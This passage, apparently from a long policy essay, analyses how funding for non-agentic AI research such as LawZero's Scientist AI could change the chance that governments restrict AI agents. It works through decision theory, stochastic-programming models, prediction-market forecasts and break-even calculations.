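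Spending is also a poor guide to the value of this research. Economists often treat what people pay to protect themselves as a minimum estimate of what lower risk is worth to them. *Risk, self-protection, and ex ante economic value* (Shogren and Crocker, 1991) shows that spending can fail to provide that minimum when a measure changes both the probability and the severity of harm. So the C$300 million that Canada and Germany gave LawZero does not establish that the research is worth at least that much.

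*Endogenous Risk and Environmental Policy* (Shogren and Crocker 1992), a later paper by the same economists, rejects the usual division between experts who assess a risk and officials who manage it. This division is how funders come to treat p as fixed. In AI funding, forecasters might supply the 10% and the funder might put it straight into a calculation. But the forecast already includes a guess about the research. Suppose the forecasters expect a 14% chance of restriction with a good alternative and 6% without one, and think there is a 50% chance of a good alternative. They will report 10%. A grant that raises the chance of a good alternative to 75% then raises the chance of restriction to 12%.

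Shogren and Crocker also warn that when one party protects itself, it may transfer the risk to someone else. If a national ban on agents drove their developers abroad, R would look higher when measured for that country alone than for the whole world.

### When the state of the world depends on the choice

Decision theorists know the fixed-probability error from the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, the student values passing at 20 without studying and 18 after studying, and failing at −3 without studying and −5 after studying. Studying lowers the value by two points whether the student passes or fails, so the student decides not to study.

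The mistake is to ignore how studying changes the chance of passing. If that chance is 80% with study and 30% without, the expected score is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × (−5) = 13.4 with study and only 3.9 without.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory that multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of the state of the world that produces it. Savage required those states to be independent of the choice, which rules out the student's reasoning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this requirement in 1965 by using the probability of each state given the choice. A fixed-probability estimate uses Savage's formula in a case that may not meet his independence requirement.

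Jeffrey's example is nuclear deterrence. For a country with nuclear weapons, war is worth −100 and peace 0. Without them, war is worth −50 and peace 50. Its rival will copy its choice. If the chance of war is the same either way, disarming is better by 50 points. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if both disarm. Arming then has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. So people who agree about the value of every outcome can recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how the policy changes the odds. Two funders of non-agentic AI could disagree for the same reason.

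Jeffrey's formula creates a different problem because a choice can be evidence of something it doesn't cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good."

Suppose half of all governments are worried about AI. Worried governments have an 80% chance of funding non-agentic research and an 18% chance of restricting agents. For the others, the chances are 20% and 2%. Among governments that fund the research, 14.8% will restrict agents, compared with 5.2% of those that don't. But the research has no effect in this example, because worry explains both decisions. A funder who used the difference of 9.6 percentage points as p′ would badly overvalue the research.

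### Making the probabilities fixed again

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that an analyst can always redefine a problem so that the states of the world don't depend on anyone's actions. Ehrlich and Becker replied that searching for probabilities that no one's actions affect would be "self-defeating". Archer and Shogren agree with them. An analyst could consider only the chance that weeds appear, which a farmer can't control, but the farmer wants to know the chance of losing the crop.

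The philosopher David Lewis redefined the states in a way that keeps the farmer's question. In his version of causal decision theory, each state of the world specifies how the things people care about depend on what they do. For AI, a state would specify whether governments would restrict agents if a good alternative existed and whether they would do so if none did. The grant can't change which of these states is true, so each state's probability can stay fixed.

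The next table divides the earlier example in this way and assumes that the grant is certain to produce the alternative. Without the alternative, governments restrict agents in the states with probabilities of 7% and 3%, for a total of 10%. With it, they restrict agents in the states with probabilities of 7% and 5%, for a total of 12%.

| When governments would restrict agents | Probability | Score without research | Score with research | Contribution to the gain |
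|---|---|---|---|---|
| With or without an alternative | 7% | 40 | 50 | +0.7 |
| Only with an alternative | 5% | 30 | 50 | +1.0 |
| Only without one, because the research reassures them | 3% | 40 | 30 | −0.3 |
| Never | 85% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | +1.4 |

More than two-thirds of the net gain comes from a state with a 5% probability. A net rise of two percentage points can be the result of a larger rise and a smaller fall. If better communication stopped the research from reassuring governments that would otherwise have acted, the 3% in the table's third row would move to the first row, making it 10% instead of 7%, and the net gain would rise from 1.4 to 2.0.

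Still, Ehrlich and Becker have a point, because nobody can observe what a government would have done both with and without the alternative. Savage's formula applies again, but the funder must now estimate the probability of each row, which is no easier than estimating p′.

### Planning models in which decisions change the odds

Companies use stochastic programming, a mathematical method for planning under uncertainty, to decide, for example, where to build warehouses before they know demand. *Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2017) reports that they usually take the probability of each scenario as given, and that models in which decisions affect the uncertainty are rare because they are cumbersome to write down. A funder with only two scenarios has no such reason to leave out the effect of its decision on their probabilities.

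In many models where a decision affects uncertainty, it affects only how soon people learn something. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) gives the example of an oil company that chooses when to exploit a well. The example assumes that the timing doesn't affect how much oil the company can recover. A prototype of Scientist AI could have this kind of value, which is separate from p′. Even if the prototype didn't influence any government, a funder who learned early that the design didn't work could stop paying for it.

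*The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier models in which the decision affects how several sets of probabilities are mixed. The grant from the start of the argument works this way. It had a one-in-five chance of producing a credible alternative, which would raise the chance of restriction from 10% to 20%. Suppose success would also raise R from 40 to 60. The expected score is then 36 after success and 31 after failure, so the grant is worth one-fifth of the 5-point difference, or 1.0. A funder who used the averages, with p at 12% and R at 44, would get only 0.68, because averaging p and R separately ignores that they rise together.

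Some restrictions also need several governments to act. *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities* (2024) studies problems in which a scenario's probability is the product of several probabilities that each depend on the decision. If the United States and China each had an independent 10% chance of restricting agents, the chance that both did would be 1%. Research that raised each country's chance to 12% would raise the joint chance to 1.44%, an increase of 44%. But governments watch one another, so their decisions may not be independent. If the two countries always acted together, the same research would raise the joint chance from 10% to 12%, an increase of only 20%. A funder interested in a joint restriction therefore needs to know how closely the countries' decisions are linked.

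A planner can also pay to reduce uncertainty. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) models a costly decision to learn about demand, which determines how uncertain demand is. For AI, the survey experiment described earlier would be a cheap way to learn something about p′.

Suppose the research is equally likely to raise the chance of restriction to 15% or lower it to 5%. Its gain is then 2.0 or zero, which averages 1.0, so a funder with another project worth 1.2 would choose the other project. If the funder could first learn which way the odds would move, it would choose the research half the time and gain 1.6 on average. That is 0.6 more than it would gain by funding the research blindly and 0.4 more than by funding the other project. The fixed-probability estimate of 1.0 gets the research's average gain right but leaves out the value of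 learning this.

### How AI safety plans treat the odds

AI safety plans often depend on conditions that might not hold. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 plan to succeed. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of success. The essay therefore recommends plans that can work in several ways. One part of Google's plan is like this because it could succeed if developers can align an early "bootstrapper" AI, if misalignment is easy to spot, or if the early system does not need to be aligned.

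This reasoning is a good case for diversifying, but it assumes the odds of each condition are fixed, and research could improve some of them. For example, whether misalignment is easy to spot depends partly on how much researchers have worked on spotting it. Suppose seven conditions each have a 95% chance of holding and the eighth has a 50% chance. The plan then has a 35% chance of success. Raising the weakest condition's chance to 60% would raise the plan's to 42%.

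The political reasoning about non-agentic AI is less consistent. Dickens takes the ban as given, which is enough to estimate the hedging value. Bengio and colleagues hope for easier global coordination, which is a reason to think such an estimate is too low.

### Counting the same gain twice

A funder who accepts that research can change the odds can still make the mistake of crediting the same change to two grants. Suppose the chance of a restriction rises from 10% to 12% only if one grantee develops an alternative and another campaigns for the law. Both are necessary because the campaigners need an alternative to point to, and someone has to bring it to lawmakers.

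| Grants made | Chance of restriction | R | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 10% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Campaign only | 10% | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 12% | 50 | 1.4 |

The researchers can truthfully claim that their work adds 1.4 given the campaign, and the campaigners that theirs adds 0.4 given the research. These claims add up to 1.8, but the two grants together achieve only 1.4, because both claims include the same 0.4.

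The right figure depends on the decision. A funder who is sure the campaign will happen anyway should value the research at 1.4. A funder paying for both should value them together. To divide the credit in a report to donors, a funder could average what each grant adds when it comes first and when it comes second. This gives the research 1.2 and the campaign 0.2, for a total of 1.4.

The same problem arises between funders. If Canada and a private foundation each believe their own money made the alternative possible, each may credit its grant with the full increase in the chance of a restriction. Each grant could then look worthwhile even if the two together cost more than the benefit was worth.

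### Correcting only one grant

A comparison is also misleading if it lets one project change the odds but holds them fixed for its competitors. Almost any AI safety work might affect the chance of a restriction. Tests that expose dangerous behaviour could worry lawmakers, and better safeguards could reassure them. The table compares four invented grants, each starting from p = 10%, R = 40 and N = 30.

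| Grant | Direct effect | Gain with fixed odds | New chance of restriction | Gain with changed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guardrails | N rises to 34 | 3.6 | 5% | 3.3 |
| Tests that expose dangerous agents | N rises to 32 | 1.8 | 15% | 2.2 |
| Non-agentic research | R rises to 50 | 1.0 | 15% | 2.0 |
| Campaign for a restriction | None | 0 | 15% | 0.5 |

With fixed odds, the tests look better than the non-agentic research, by 1.8 to 1.0. If the funder corrects only the research, its value rises to 2.0 and it ranks above the tests. If the funder corrects every grant, the tests rise to 2.2 and rank above the research again. In this example, correcting one grant produces a worse ranking than correcting none.

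The campaign makes it easy to check whether a funder is being consistent. It works only by changing the odds of a restriction, so if those odds are fixed, its value is zero however well its organisers run it. A funder who pays for such campaigns already believes that money can change the odds, and should ask whether money spent on research can change them too.

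## Forecasts and a rough estimate of the effect's size

The funder's 10% chance of restriction was only an example. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of whether governments will restrict AI agents as a class, or of how much a non-agentic alternative would change the odds. But forecasts of related limits on AI help show whether 10% is a reasonable starting point.

### The closest forecasts

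The most useful forecast comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts. The panel also includes "superforecasters", most of whom scored in the top 2% in a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from a survey in May and June 2026.

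The other forecasts come from websites. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2025) show the odds on two prediction markets, where traders bet on events. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* combines the predictions of the site's users. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a small play-money market.

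| Event | Source and date | Chance | Difference from a restriction on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | Blocking one product is enough, whether or not it is an agent |
| A US law limits the creation, training, use or export of language-model products | Solflare, March 2026 | 32% by January 2027 | A ban on "performing actions on the web" counts, but so does a narrow export rule |
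| A US law bans or limits certain AI systems, or requires human oversight | BetaPoly, $98,100 traded, May 2026 | 27% by the end of 2026 | A mild oversight rule counts |
| The US and China join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Metaculus, 22 forecasters, August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Monitoring alone counts |
| Major powers agree an enforced moratorium on frontier AI | Manifold, March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 | Covers advanced predictors as well as agents |

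Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2025, Manifold's page for *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* also showed odds on related questions. Traders put a 50% chance on the United States requiring a licence to develop frontier models by 2028, but only 16% on a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027.

Forecasts about AI restraint can also go out of date within months. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a 13% chance of a pause before 2027, but OpenAI paused training in September. In hindsight, traders then seem to have overreacted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported those odds on 10 October, but Anthropic did not announce its delay until the end of November. Most of the forecasts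 in the table were made before the Hugging Face break-in, and all were made before the midterm elections.

The expert panel's forecast of 50% by 2030 is much too high for a restriction on agents, because it covers any single blocked release. A broad US limit on agents would probably need a new law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for the law, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks milder measures, such as mandatory incident reports, might get that many votes.

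So 10% is a defensible estimate of the chance that the US will pass a law by 2035 that takes most general-purpose agents off the market, but 5% or 20% would be equally defensible.

### Do forecasters expect a crisis first?

The expert panel also forecast major AI disasters, meaning events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. If one happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of a major disaster by 2031, far below the 50% chance of a blocked release by 2030. The experts therefore seem to expect governments to block a release without waiting for a major disaster, which is evidence against the view that only crises lead to restrictions. But blocking one release is a small step, and a smaller incident might still prompt it.

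Agreements between the United States and China seem to depend more on a crisis. In Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis". Shapira reports in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security firm Gladstone AI, expect an emergency deal after an AI incident kills many people. They think a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. If they are right, leaders would negotiate in a hurry, and a non-agentic alternative could help only if it already existed.

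Panelists who expected restrictions to come late reasoned that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. This reasoning resembles the pre-emption argument.

### Three cases

The effect of a research programme on the chance of restriction is the product of three factors:

- Success: the chance that the funding yields an alternative that lawmakers find credible and that would not otherwise exist.
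- Timing: the chance that the alternative arrives before the main decision about agents.
- Response: the rise in the chance of restriction if it does.

The values below are rough judgements for illustration. They apply to a programme about the size of LawZero's, compared with no such research.

| Case | Success | Timing | Response | Effect on the chance of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 25% | 0.5 points | 0.006 points |
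| Central | 20% | 50% | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| High | 50% | 75% | 15 points | 5.6 points |

In the central case, the chance of restriction rises by 0.20 × 0.50 × 3 = 0.3 percentage points, from 10% to 10.3%. In the high case, it rises to 15.6%.

**Success.** LawZero has a mathematical safety case but has not yet shown that a Scientist AI can do useful work, and a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. Ambitious philanthropic projects often need several difficult things to go right. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster asked about a project to end the common cold gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. LawZero's task is easier in one respect, because it can reuse most of the methods behind existing language models, so the central case is 20%. In the low case, Scientist AI turns out to be little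 more useful than today's chatbots, which would remain legal anyway. In the high case, lawmakers accept a promising prototype, as the ozone negotiators accepted the promise of CFC substitutes.

**Timing.** The expert panel's dates for the first blocked release give a rough timetable for the main decision about agents. If the decision is as likely as the blocked release to come by any given year, an alternative ready in 2028 has a 75% chance of arriving before it, one ready in 2030 has a 50% chance, and one ready in 2034 has a 25% chance.

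These figures could be too high if AI progresses quickly. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and says a plan that assumes more time is not a good one. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* expects slower progress, with a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. On the other hand, governments may decide more than once, so an alternative that isn't ready for the first law could still help to tighten it.

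The central figure adapts the earlier crisis example, in which replacing 60% of agents' benefits raised the share of crises that lead to a restriction from 20% to 35%. If non-agentic systems can replace only 24% of the benefits, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the share rises from 20% to 26%. With a 10% chance of a crisis each year, that adds 2.7 percentage points, or about 3, to the chance of a restriction over five years.

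The low figure of 0.5 is near the bottom of the range that the studies of industrial pollution suggested. The high figure of 15 assumes that governments weigh costs closely. In the example where the perceived harm could be anything up to $111 billion, replacing 24% of the benefits added 22 points. The high figure is below 22 because fear of foreign rivals would reduce the effect.

### Which factor matters most

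Response does, by a wide margin. Starting from the central case and changing one factor at a time gives these results:

| Factor changed | Effect with its low value | Effect with its high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.075 points | 0.75 points | 10 |
| Timing | 0.15 points | 0.45 points | 3 |
| Response | 0.05 points | 1.5 points | 30 |

Response is also the hardest factor to forecast. The funder wants to know how one event would change the chance of another, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

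If each factor is independent and equally likely to take its low, central or high value, the average effect is 0.25 × 0.50 × 6.17, or 0.77 points, which differs from the central case. Most of that average comes from the possibility that governments respond strongly. A funder who cares about the average result should therefore not plan around the central case alone.

None of the three cases includes a negative response, but a guardrail could cause one by reassuring lawmakers and making restriction less likely. Suppose the programme has a 50% chance of producing a guardrail that lawmakers trust, and a 60% chance of producing it in time. If the guardrail then lowered the chance of restriction by 1.3 percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.50 × 0.60 × 1.3, or about 0.4 points, which would more than cancel the central gain of 0.3. Even a little reassurance could make the overall effect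 negative, because the guardrail is so much more likely to arrive.

### Does a half-competitive design change anything?

Preparing non-agentic AI may not change the decision of a single government with a settled view of the harm from agents. If a ban would cost $100 billion a year in lost benefits and ministers put the harm at $70 billion, an alternative that replaces 10% or 25% of those benefits lowers the ban's cost to $90 billion or $75 billion, which is still more than the harm. The ban becomes worthwhile if the alternative replaces 31%, because its cost then falls to $69 billion.

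But the funder doesn't know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, each extra percentage point of benefits replaced has the same small chance of crossing it, so the expected effect rises steadily. The expected effect stays flat only over ranges where the funder has good reason to think no government's threshold lies.

A predictor that matches agents in half of their tasks could support a restriction on those tasks, as pump sprays did for CFC aerosols, whereas one that is half as good as an agent at everything might not replace agents anywhere, because every user would notice the loss. Laws like REACH, under which regulators assess alternatives separately for each use, would reinforce this difference. Matching agents in one field may therefore raise the chance of a restriction more than making modest progress in five.

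### One more grant

Governments have already promised LawZero up to C$300 million, so most funders are deciding whether to add to an existing programme. A grant of C$10 million would increase that budget by one-thirtieth. If the effect grows in proportion to the money, the grant would add a thirtieth of 0.3 points, or 0.01 points.

Research may instead need a minimum amount of money before it achieves anything. Suppose the programme would deliver its full 0.3 points once its funding reached that minimum, which is equally likely to be any amount from C$300 million to C$600 million. The grant would then have a one-in-thirty chance of raising funding to the minimum, so its expected effect would again be 0.01 points. If the minimum could be as high as C$3.3 billion, because only a full-scale model would persuade anyone, the chance would be one in 300 and the expected effect 0.001 points.

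A grant might also help by speeding up the work. Between 2028 and 2030, the timing factor falls from 75% to 50%, or about one percentage point a month, so finishing a month earlier would add 0.20 × 0.01 × 3, or 0.006 points. That is more than half of the grant's effect in the proportional case. Money that removes a delay, such as by paying for computing power researchers are waiting for, could therefore be unusually valuable.

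Slowing AI down would also give non-agentic research more time. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Non-agentic research would gain about that much time if the decision about agents has to come before those milestones.

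### How large the effect would have to be

The estimate of 0.3 points is the product of three guesses, and the high case is 900 times the low one, so it is certainly not a measurement. One objection is that nobody should trust a number that looks so much more precise than the guesses behind it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* similarly argues that estimates of the probability of human extinction hide vague intuitions behind "a facade of quantification".

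The funder can avoid relying on it by working backwards from the decision. In the earlier valuation example, a successful alternative raised the average score of futures with a restriction from 40 to 50, while futures without one scored 30. At a 10% chance of restriction, that was worth 1.0. With only a 20% chance of success, the fixed-probability estimate is 0.20. Each extra percentage point in the chance of restriction is worth another 0.2, so

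Break-even effect = (gain from the best other project − 0.20) ÷ 0.2

| Gain from the best other project | Break-even effect | Response needed, with success at 20% and timing at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 0.25 | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.30 | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 0.60 | 2 points | 20 points |

The central effect of 0.3 points adds 0.06, which raises the value of the research from 0.20 to 0.26. This changes the decision only if the best other project is worth between those two figures. If that project is worth 0.60, even the high response of 15 points is too small, and the funder can ignore the effect without a more careful estimate. If it is worth 0.30, the funder has to make one guess about politics, instead of a chain of three guesses, which is whether a credible alternative would raise the chance of restriction from 10% to at least 15%.

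The central effect adds 30% to the fixed-probability estimate whether Scientist AI's chance of success is 5% or 50%, because that chance multiplies the value of the alternative under a restriction and the effect on the odds by the same amount. The same 30% applies to a C$10 million grant if the grant works only by making success more likely. Two funders who disagree about whether Scientist AI will work can therefore agree on what percentage to add to the fixed-probability estimate.

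Their views on restriction matter far more. If futures with a restriction scored 70 without the alternative and 80 with it, each percentage point added to the probability of a restriction would be worth 0.5. The effect needed to break even with a project worth 0.30 would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points, and the effect in the central case would be large enough. If restricted futures scored no better than unrestricted ones, no increase in the probability of a restriction could justify the grant. These scores depend partly on how likely unrestricted agents are to cause a catastrophe, and the complaint about unreliable probabilities is strongest for that estimate.

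A funder choosing between two options of similar value could pay for a better estimate of how much a non-agentic alternative changes the chance of restrictions. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a restriction by 2035 with and without a credible alternative in 2028. The question should specify that a private donor paid for the alternative, so that forecasters don't take the funding as a sign that the government is worried.
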